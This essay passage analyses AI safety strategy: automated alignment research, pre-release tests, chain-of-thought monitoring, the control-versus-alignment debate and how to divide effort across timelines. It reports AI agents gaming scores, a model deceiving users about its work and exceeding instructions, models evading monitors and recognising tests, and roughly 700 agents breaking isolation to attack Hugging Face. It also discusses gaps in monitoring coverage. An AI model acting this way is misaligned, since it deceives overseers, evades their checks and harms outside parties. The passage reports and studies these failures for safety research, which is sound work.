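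For each fault, the process ran as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the fault in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.
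4. The automated researcher trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.
5. The agents shared their scores and code, then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives a score of 40%, and failing to improve on even one benchmark makes the score zero.

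For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, reduced nearly every fault in longer simulated conversations, and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans.

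The comparison favors the AI because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them. The winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised its score. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They conclude that AI can supply many promising methods for humans to refine, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour they paid people.

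Most of the agents' methods were versions of known techniques. On power seeking, for example, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy (agreeing with the user), the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. The agents seem good at searching among known approaches. That is useful under a deadline, but it is little evidence that they can do the conceptual work that Soares considers slowest.

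*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that AI agents also outperformed human researchers at working out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This problem is closer to the alignment of very capable systems.

Chen and colleagues also tried having one model align a slightly more capable one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Plans for automated alignment research would require repeating this step many times. But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, which is less than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about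 14 points a year, as of September. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

The later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents need a benchmark to improve on, and no benchmark exists for a fault that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through a lot more reinforcement learning. They also warn that more serious faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Each experiment would then take much longer than 30 minutes, and alignment could progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

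A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The agents weren't trying hard to hide what they did, so the low rate is weak evidence about an AI that would try hard to hide its cheating.

How much this kind of automation helps Person A depends on how much of the missing research resembles it. Suppose that a share *a* of the work consists of well-measured problems on which AI makes research ten times as fast, while the rest continues at today's pace. The research as a whole then runs at

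1 / (1 − 0.9*a*)

times today's pace. With two years left, A needs a speed of 1.5 to finish the three-year case, which requires *a* to be at least 37%. Finishing the five-year case as well would require 67%. If only a quarter of the work is of this kind, A's risk stays at 70%.

### Tests that led OpenAI to hold back a model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done for users. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

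The tests found a fault before release and the company acted on it, as near-term plans require. The tests also showed that alignment can get worse from one version to the next, so a developer can't assume a good result carries over.

This was probably an easy case, however. A model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and Zvi reports that Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. A developer would find it harder to shelve a popular model over a few ambiguous signs of scheming. OpenAI also hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later versions. If the company keeps changing the training until the tests look good, it risks selecting a model that passes them without being aligned, which is the problem Bowman warned about.

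Tests before use also miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that staff had begun using internally. They saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring and restored limited access. This is very close to Bowman's method of catching a fault and trying again. It seems to have worked, but it relied on the first failures being small enough to recover from.

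### Reading a model's reasoning

Many near-term plans, including Hobbhahn's, treat chain-of-thought monitoring as a main defense. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model in September, reports that Astra was better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehavior.

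But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it stresses that most of the evasion happened because testers asked for it. The results don't establish that Astra would choose to evade monitors without being asked.

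The loss of monitorability also makes the drop in flags harder to interpret. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of the misbehavior a monitor detects. If the model misbehaved just as often but the share detected fell from 80% to 40%, the number of flags would still halve. According to Forkast, OpenAI's system card (the model's safety report) also found that monitors looking only at Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence against this explanation. The improvement may well be real, but a developer could be more confident of that if both kinds of monitoring had improved.

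OpenAI's Astra model uses a looped transformer, a design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts were less concerned about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent. They worried that other companies might take the design further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, since others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

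Hobbhahn's fallback is control that doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning. It would rely heavily on monitoring actions, which reveal a plan later than reasoning does. If a model intends to sabotage an experiment, a monitor that reads its reasoning can stop the sabotage in advance. Without access to the reasoning, the monitor may have to recognize the sabotage from a few harmless-looking changes to a program.

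A monitor also can't catch harmful actions it never checks. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent activity, from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, was eligible for monitoring. If a monitor caught 90% of the harmful actions it checked, it would catch between 68% and 85% of all harmful actions. METR also found weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

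### Models that recognize tests

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. Forkast reports that when Apollo Research tested Astra at a high level of reasoning effort, 41.1% of samples showed signs that the model knew it was being tested. Good behavior in those samples is weaker evidence of good behavior in real use. Recognizing a test is not misbehavior, though, and a well-aligned model might do it just as often.

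As with Bowman's bumpers, running more tests helps only if they don't all fail in the same cases. A model might recognize the same 41% of tests every time, and those could easily be the most important ones, because scenarios in which an AI could seize power or escape are rare in ordinary work and tend to look staged.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it, from oversight gaming, in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI can currently measure metagaming only when the model puts it into words, so the measured rate could fall as models write down less of what they are doing, even if the real rate stays the same.

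A few days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to explain that an absence of observed failures does not show that Astra is reliable in all settings. This greatly limits how far test results can justify approving a system.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious failure so far happened in July 2026, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that the company's agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

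Monitoring did not stop the attack, in which 700 agents acted together outside their limits. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack had ended. That is a long delay for a developer that relies on control.

According to METR, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test scored them, and it found no sign that they tried to gain lasting power, which is somewhat reassuring. That makes the attack look like an extreme form of reward hacking, one of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced in small models. The methods may also work on more capable models, but the incident shows how much more harm the same fault can do when a model is skilled at hacking and running as hundreds of copies.

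The number of agents also matters for plans that rely on many copies of an AI. Nearly 60% of these agents joined the attack. Copies of one model can share its faults, so a thousand copies checking one another's research don't provide a thousand independent opinions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident as one of the reasons for strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the resulting changes. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use of models with tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolation, so that staff can find weaknesses first. The paper concludes that containment alone is not enough for highly capable models.

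The new system has also had setbacks. In September, a research model gained limited internet access during training, which led OpenAI to pause. But the company noticed and contained the incident itself. Judging by the two cases, the safeguards seem to have improved a good deal in two months, though the models were still finding gaps in them.

### Wentworth's objection

All of this evidence concerns today's systems. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that making early systems safe would leave most of the danger untouched. His argument goes roughly like this:

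1. Superintelligence will very probably kill or disempower humanity unless people solve some hard technical problems before building it.
2. Advocates of control hope that earlier AI, about as capable as people, can solve those problems if developers can stop it from scheming.
3. But the earlier AI doesn't have to scheme to fail. It can produce research that looks good and is wrong.
4. The developer can't safely check the research by building a superintelligence and seeing what happens.
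5. The developer therefore believes it has a solution, builds the superintelligence, and finds out too late.

Wentworth calls the flawed research "slop" and gives several ways researchers could fail to catch it. The AI might flatter the company's researchers with clever arguments for their favorite ideas. Someone might ask it to look for problems in its own proposal and get a convincing defense with a subtle flaw. Or a researcher might correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming and take this as a sign that its work is right.

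He accepts that early AI might scheme successfully, and thinks the 2% to 20% probability that many researchers give is sensible, but he thinks much more of the total risk comes later. He also doubts that methods developed for early systems will carry over to later ones. If a future model's reasoning were as long as the records of a whole society, people could read only a tiny fraction of it, and what the model's individual parts wrote might have little to do with what the whole system did.

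Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, develop a similar worry in more detail. They set aside both sabotage and the possibility that nobody finds a solution, since in the latter case people would at least know they had failed. What remains is research with errors that neither people nor AI notice. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarizes their reasons for expecting such errors to be worse when AI does the research:

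- Training selects for mistakes that human reviewers miss.
- AI makes mistakes unlike those people are used to catching.
- Its solutions may depend on arguments that people cannot evaluate.
- Systems with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

The selection problem can occur without deception. If an AI tends to make 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can spot 90 of them, training on the reviewers' judgments removes those 90 and leaves the other 10. The reviewers then find nothing wrong, so they are most confident in the AI when its only remaining mistakes are ones they can't spot.

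### How defenders of control reply

Shlegeris, whose group's work Wentworth was mainly criticizing, replied that the post was a reasonable account of control's limits but a poor argument against giving control perhaps 20% of safety research. He thinks stopping early AI from escaping or sabotaging research is good in almost any future. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, and thinks control methods would probably reduce the risk even from moderately superhuman systems. Mark Xu argues in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* that control is much more tractable than alignment, because people already have a lot of experience guarding secrets against insiders.

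Another defender, in the discussion of Wentworth's post, said that control is meant to let early AI help produce AI that is trustworthy and capable enough to replace the humans working on safety. That later AI could then take on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. Carlsmith relies on early systems in a similar way in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, where he proposes automating the most checkable research first. He adds that these systems could also generate evidence of danger.

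One commenter put numbers on Wentworth's argument, assuming a 10% risk of catastrophe from early AI and 99% from later AI. Humanity then survives both with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%. In this example, spending a billion dollars on control lowers the first risk to 5%, while spending it on aligning later systems lowers the second to 98%. Either use of the money roughly doubles the odds of surviving the stage it targets. The first row of the table gives the commenter's results, and the other rows apply the same rule to smaller risks from later AI.

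| Risk from later AI | Survival with no extra spending | With more spending on control | With more spending on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

The commenter concluded that both kinds of spending are worthwhile. But in the first row alignment does 18 times as much good, which supports Wentworth if researchers have to choose. His case weakens as the later risk falls, and when that risk is 10%, the two kinds of spending do equal good.

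The table also assumes that control does nothing to reduce the risk from later AI, which defenders of control deny. In the first row, control would do as much good as alignment spending if it also lowered the later risk from 99% to about 98.1%. So the dispute depends mostly on whether controlled AI would produce any sound alignment research.

A different objection from the discussion is that companies would use controlled AI to speed up capabilities as well. If AI makes safety research *s* times as fast and capability research *c* times as fast, a deadline that was *T* years away arrives in *T*/*c* years, and researchers complete

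*sT*/*c*

years' worth of safety work before it. When the two speeds are equal, nobody has gained anything. With *s* = 3 and *c* = 2, Person A's two years would yield three years' worth, and the risk would fall to 30%. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to nearly any plan that doesn't include a pause, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan.

Control might also prevent the small disasters that would otherwise alarm people into acting. Another commenter expected nearly the opposite, that controlled AI would help produce convincing evidence of the danger. The Hugging Face incident offers some support for both views, since OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after a failure, partly because of what investigators learned.

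### What each side would have to show

Eight months after his post, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris doesn't. Wentworth would need evidence for that expectation to justify moving people away from control. In the incidents of 2026, agents broke rules in pursuit of a score, which is worrying, but this doesn't settle the disagreement because there was no sign of a long-term plan hidden from developers.

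He would also have to show that reviewers can't catch bad AI research. Experimenters could give reviewers alignment papers with known errors, let them use the best available AI, and count the errors they miss. If reviewers kept missing a large share as the AI improved, his worry would look well founded. Wentworth already sees a similar pattern in existing models, which do their most impressive work in mathematics and programming contests, where checking is easiest. METR's finding that models could not design useful evaluations fits his view, though in that case people noticed the designs were bad.

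Defenders of control have to show that methods AI develops on one generation of models also work on the next. They could test this by having AI develop a method on current models, recording what it should achieve on the next generation, and then applying it unchanged. Chen and colleagues' trial with Claude Sonnet 5 is an early step, although the agent could adjust its method to the newer model as it went along. Several successes across larger gaps between models would be much stronger evidence, but they would not prove that the method works on superintelligence, because nobody can test that final step in advance.

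Developers would also have to halt development once AI is good enough to take over safety work, as in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, and no research result can guarantee that they will. If they don't, Wentworth could still be right about the eventual outcome even if early AI is perfectly safe.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Another way to judge current methods is to compare them with what OpenAI says it would need to call its training safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

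Developers have more often tied safety checks to a model's release, but OpenAI now treats training itself as dangerous enough to need justifying. That makes sense after an incident involving a model it had not released. OpenAI also put a large training run on hold in August partly to gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

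But the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behavior that nobody predicted. Evidence about one model may therefore be of little use in judging the next. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still new, although other safety-critical industries have long used them.

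Testing falls well short of that standard. If a model completes *n* representative tasks without a serious failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A perfect record on 54,000 tasks, the size of OpenAI's simulation, would put the limit at one failure in 18,000. A company running a million tasks could still have more than 50 serious failures a day if it ran that many daily. Astra's record wasn't perfect, and the calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. To support a stronger claim, developers would need other evidence, such as an understanding of why the model behaves as it does or proof that its safeguards work when it misbehaves.

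Zvi wrote that he didn't know whether the proposal would be enough, but that it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on October 1, three days after publishing the guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By November it had added safety cases to its process, but it still wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and depends heavily on security and isolation during training. OpenAI evidently considers its methods good enough to continue under those restrictions. Such restrictions get harder to maintain as models become better at finding ways around them, and they do nothing to make the model itself trustworthy enough to take over safety research.

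## How to divide effort when the timeline is uncertain

Forecasters disagree by decades about when dangerous AI will arrive, and nobody can yet test whether near-term safety methods will work on it. People who want to lower the risk still have to choose what to do this year. A researcher who spends the year advising legislators can't also spend it on alignment, and funders face the same tradeoff with their money.

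### The 2022 proposal to buy time

In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were trying to solve alignment directly. They argued for lowering this to about 50% and having the other half work on delaying dangerous AI.

Their main argument was that a researcher who works on alignment for a year adds one person's work, while someone who delays dangerous AI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year. That includes the best researchers, who they thought might be 50 to 100 times as productive as the median. They also expected more people to be good at gaining time than at alignment research, and hoped that efforts to gain time would build trust between companies. They roughly estimated that an hour spent gaining time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of good research, but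 they were still revising the calculation and did not publish it with the essay.

A reader called Emrik turned the main argument into a test. Suppose *R* equally productive researchers have *T* years left. One who stops doing research loses *T* years of work, and a delay of *d* years adds *R* × *d* years of work across the field. Switching is therefore worthwhile if

*d* > *T*/*R*.

With 300 researchers and two years left, an average researcher who leaves to work on slowing AI has to cause an expected delay of only 2.4 days to make up for the lost research. In Lifland's modeling, Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run gained about that much time, so a person who brought it about would have roughly made up for leaving. Someone 50 times as productive as the average would need to gain four months, which is why Larsen and colleagues wanted the best researchers to stay in research.

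The test is harder to pass for the whole proposal. Moving 90 of the 300 researchers for two years would lose 180 researcher-years of work. To make up for that, the 90 would have to delay dangerous AI by about seven months, even if all 300 did alignment research in the added time. That is slightly longer than the delay MIRI researchers expected from an entire American pause.

A reader, Linch, objected that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to make AI more capable. Work on gaining time might therefore be 100 times less efficient on average than alignment research, Linch thought, and a person would have to be unusually good at it to make up the difference. Another reader replied that perhaps only about 30 of the alignment researchers and 3,000 of the others actually advance their fields. The ratio would be the same, but the remaining 270 alignment researchers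 could more plausibly influence 3,000 people. A third reader argued that the ratio was irrelevant because opposition from a larger field reduces the value of both kinds of work.

Linch answered that a company would gladly adopt an alignment method that was cheap and easy to use, but would resist a delay because it goes directly against the company's interests. This part of the objection still seems right. The ratio is less convincing, because nobody has to persuade 30,000 people one at a time. OpenAI's leaders stopped most work on the company's best models with a single decision in September 2026, and a law could stop several companies at once.

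Another commenter thought doubling a small research field would be much easier than stopping many companies from doing what they have strong incentives to do. The commenter also pointed out that close to half the field might already be gaining time as the essay defined it, since the definition included safety tests, demonstrations of alignment failures and much of the work of companies' own safety teams. For those people, moving from 80% to 50% would partly have meant relabeling work they already did.

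Larsen and colleagues especially liked Beth Barnes's project, later METR, to develop tests for dangerous models. They hoped such tests might persuade several companies to slow down, perhaps by years. Tests have since led OpenAI to hold back a model, but they haven't delayed the whole field by anything close to a year. The examples Larsen and colleagues gave were almost all technical research and outreach to technical people. A commenter called Mau warned that they were neglecting government, which now seems to be the only actor able to delay the field by several years.

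### How advocacy can do harm

Efforts to delay dangerous AI can also make it arrive sooner. Larsen himself thought the best argument against the proposal was that slowing the most careful companies might let a less careful one reach dangerous AI first.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, worried more about the effect on the people doing the advocacy. He expected them to be tempted to exaggerate for political influence, and thought a community devoted to advocacy would soon stop thinking clearly. He also thought that telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them want to help build it, and that vague concern about safety could turn into a fight over who controls AI or produce badly designed rules. He still considered gaining time one of the best uses of his own career, but the idea of 10,000 people attempting it together frightened him.

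Rohin Shah raised a more practical problem in reply to the sequel, *Ways to buy time*. He thought that roughly half the suggested projects would do harm if done badly. He considered the other half excellent, but thought people could do them best by joining the safety and governance teams at AI companies. Shah had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and only two gave an argument he did not find clearly flawed. He feared that if many people produced demonstrations of AI going wrong, the one that spread furthest would not be the most accurate.

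Emrik's test is much harder to pass if advocacy can also do harm. If someone's advocacy would gain five days when it went well and lose five when it went badly, it would need a 74% chance of going well to match the 2.4 days.

Shah's sample was small and he was the only judge, but he may still be right that hundreds of extra people could not usefully do this work, though for a different reason. In 2022, the main task was to convince people that the risk was real. By late 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and the heads of leading companies were calling for some restraint. Governments now lack workable laws and ways to verify a pause, and a few experts can contribute more to those than many enthusiasts can.

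### Where one more unit of effort does the most good

The two-year model can be used to compare a campaign for a halt with work that speeds up research. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a four-year halt by 2 percentage points. The halt would lower Person A's risk by 60 points, so the campaign lowers it by 2% of 60, or 1.2 points. Suppose the same effort could instead raise the chance of doubling the pace of research by 5 points. Doubling the pace would lower A's risk by 40 points, so this work lowers it by 5% of 40, or 2 points. The campaign does more good only if it raises the chance of a halt by more than 3.3 points.

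That result depends on there being exactly two years left. The table gives A's risk for other deadlines.

| Years left | Neither | Four-year halt | Doubled research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose that A doesn't know the deadline and gives each of the four deadlines a 25% chance. On average, a halt would lower the risk by 35 points and doubled research would lower it by 15. The campaign then has to raise the chance of a halt by only 2.1 points to do as much good as the research. Uncertainty favors the halt here because a halt adds four years whatever the deadline, while doubled research comes too late to help if only one year is left.

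But a campaign is also least likely to succeed if there is only a year left. If it had no effect in that case, it would have to raise the chance of a halt by 3.75 points in the others, which is more than it needed when A was sure of having two years. So a less certain deadline can strengthen or weaken the case for a campaign, depending on how quickly the campaign could work.

The comparison also treats the two efforts as if each succeeded or failed alone. If A already has the four-year halt, doubling the pace of research removes only the remaining 10 points of risk instead of 40. The two efforts are partly substitutes for A, so it makes sense to favor whichever is easier to achieve.

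If safety needs ten years of research and only two years remain, a halt and faster research are complements, meaning that neither helps without the other. A four-year halt alone gives six years' worth of research, and doubling the speed of research alone gives four. Together they give (2 + 4) × 2 = 12 years' worth, which is enough.

Needing both a halt and doubled research can reverse the order of priorities. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance of happening, doubled research has a 30% chance, and neither affects the other. The chance of getting both is 3%. Adding two percentage points to the halt's chance raises this to 3.6%, while adding five to the research's chance raises it only to 3.5%. The campaign for a halt was the worse choice for Person A, but it is slightly better here because both are necessary and the halt is less likely. Even both together would not help Person B.

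### The cost of acting on the wrong deadline

Policies that make sense with a short deadline can do damage if the deadline turns out to be long. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, sorted policies by how much their supporters would regret them in that case. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, though he was writing about his own views. Until then he had advocated only measures he thought useful on any timeline:

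- independent testing of AI models
- government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
- better security at AI companies
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity

Clark thought the less drastic options would almost certainly be insufficient if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, but he expected to regret the more drastic ones if it did not. Extreme security would make work at AI companies miserable and slow, and the companies might abandon it after a few years. Mandatory testing could provoke the kind of opposition that met SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, in 2024. Loud warnings about a particular danger could, if the danger did not appear, make officials less willing to listen the next time. They could also give somebody the idea of causing it.

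Clark left the question open, but his own company has since moved toward the drastic options. Amodei now wants testing to be mandatory.

Investing in more chips and electricity is a weak point in Clark's list of safe choices because it speeds up AI development. A large stock of chips also makes a later halt harder to enforce and more dangerous if the halt collapses, so someone who expects a short timeline could greatly regret the investment. Better security and independent testing are much safer choices because they help companies develop AI carefully and help governments halt development.

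A halt that comes too early can use up political support, as a false alarm does. Triage similarly uses up time that longer research needs. Suppose an important line of research takes eight years and its steps must be done in order. If the deadline is nine years away and everyone spends the first two years on quick projects, the research will finish a year late, and hiring more people later won't recover the lost time.

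Planning for a long deadline when the real one is short instead wastes effort on slow projects that finish too late. With the four equally likely deadlines used above, a two-year project would finish in time in three of the four cases, and a five-year project in only one. So the five-year project would have to be three times as valuable to justify the same effort, as some research into the foundations of alignment might be.

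People who wrongly assume a short deadline can usually change course later, but those who wrongly assume a long one may not get the chance. This is a good reason to give the short deadline more weight than its probability alone would justify, but it doesn't require abandoning slow research. If Soares is right that the slowest work depends on a sequence of ideas rather than the number of people, a few small teams can keep it going while taking little away from other work.

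### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

Some people go further and say they should plan mainly for short timelines because their work would matter most then, since fewer people will have joined the field and each one will make more difference. Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* examines this argument by comparing how much good a given person or sum of money could do if AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It sets aside how likely each date is.

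There are several reasons to focus on the early date. Governments and other institutions will have had less time to act by then, so more of the risk will remain for others to reduce. The AI safety community also has closer connections to the leading companies now than it may have later, especially if governments or Chinese developers take the lead. But a later date gives people more time to train researchers, invest money and learn what works. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this field, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year.

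Forethought adds a consideration that people often leave out. Preventing a takeover by AI is worth more if the world that survives goes well. In one of its two estimates for 2027, the surviving world has a 76% chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, a 97% chance of avoiding other catastrophes, a 57% chance of putting people with good enough values in charge, and a 50% chance of then avoiding serious mistakes about what to aim for. Each probability assumes success on the previous ones, so the overall value is

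0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21,

where 1 is the best future people could achieve. The same calculation gives 0.27 for 2035, about 30% more. Forethought's second estimate is far more pessimistic, at 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, but the later date is again better, by about 50%. A person should therefore plan for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30% to 50% more in that case than in 2035, supposing the two dates are equally likely.

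Many of these inputs are acknowledged guesses, and the two estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold. The comparison between dates is more stable than the values, but the estimates come from two people who co-wrote the same note and may share some mistakes.

The probability of each date can easily matter more than this adjustment. For someone who gives 2027 a 30% chance and 2035 a 70% chance, work aimed at 2027 is the better choice only if it would reduce risk in the 2027 case by about 3 to 3.6 times as much as work aimed at 2035 would in the 2035 case. If the chance of 2027 is 60%, the two need only be about equally effective. Most of the AI Futures Project's forecasters could therefore plan for 2027 without a special argument about leverage, while someone who accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's dates would need a very strong one.

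Forethought recommends different planning dates for different groups. Experts and policymakers who can start useful work immediately should probably plan for the early date, and funders for a date nearer 2035. People whose main concern is how good the future will be if humanity avoids a takeover should tentatively plan for 2045.

### Working on the likely plan or the best one

Greenblatt described five plans in 2025, and the safest was also one of the least likely. He recommended concentrating on Plan C, in which a leading company uses its short lead to work on safety, and Plan D, in which a small team does what safety work it can inside an indifferent company. That focus makes the company's staff and leaders the most important people to influence.

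*The current bottleneck is political will* draws nearly the opposite lesson from Greenblatt's numbers. His estimated risk falls from about 45% under Plan D to 7% under Plan A, and most of this difference comes from how hard governments and companies try. Companies have known most of the basic safety practices for years but don't adopt them under competitive pressure, so somebody has to make companies adopt them.

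The same estimates can support either conclusion. Moving the world from Plan D to Plan A removes 38 points of risk, so each extra point of probability for that change lowers risk by 0.38 points. If Plan D is otherwise nearly certain, improving it enough to lower its risk from 45% to 44% reduces overall risk as much as making Plan A 2.6 points more likely. Ten researchers inside a company might well improve Plan D that much, whereas making Plan A that much more likely would be a large change in world politics. But a senior official might have a much better chance of achieving that change.

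Greenblatt has since also spoken in favor of working on the ambitious plan. In July 2026, Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quoted him as saying that *AI 2040*'s version of Plan A is unlikely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. He thinks it would help even if governments adopted only part of it or did it badly, because verification and openness about research would achieve a good deal on their own. Soares doubts that the plan would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development. If a failed attempt at one plan makes another more likely, a person can work on the first without relying entirely on its success.

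*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes this a general recommendation. Many published plans work only if every one of several conditions holds. With eight independent conditions, each 90% likely to hold, a plan has only a 43% chance of working. If three independent plans each had a 40% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. An older proposal, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, likewise recommends four kinds of work, including safety standards and information security, each of which could greatly improve the odds even if the other three went poorly.

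Pursuing several plans has drawbacks that this arithmetic leaves out. Splitting the same people among three plans lowers the chance that each succeeds. The plans may also share a weakness. For example, all three could fail if the deadline comes earlier than anyone expected. If safety needs both a halt and faster research, neither is enough alone, so treating them as separate alternatives would greatly overstate the chance of success.

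### What each decision-maker can do

A researcher can change direction within months but can usually do only one thing well. Larsen and colleagues thought people could often tell after 6 to 12 months of trying whether they had a reasonable chance of becoming one of the best alignment researchers. They advised people who had that chance to continue and the rest to consider working to gain time. If the deadline is a year or two away, researchers have less time to retrain, so their present skills should count for more. Someone who already knows how to audit models can help companies and governments immediately, but someone who would first need two years of training in international law should probably choose that path only if they expect a later deadline.

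A company doesn't have to choose between restraint and research, because it controls its staff, its computing power and the pace of its work. It can decide how much of its lead to use for safety, though it can't give the whole field several more years. Anthropic has already moved technical staff from training models to safety work, a change it could reverse if the danger turned out to be further away. A company can often limit its regret by choosing measures it can quickly strengthen or relax.

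Funders can prepare for several deadlines at once, which is much harder for one person. Forethought doubts that they could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars on a short timeline, because there would be too few qualified people. On a longer timeline, they could build organizations gradually and might eventually pay for large numbers of AI researchers. This argues for funding nearly every good project that can start immediately and saving much of the remaining money. But savings are useless if the deadline passes before they are spent, so a funder who expects a short timeline should accept weaker projects now. Funders are also well placed to support the slow research that companies in a hurry would drop.

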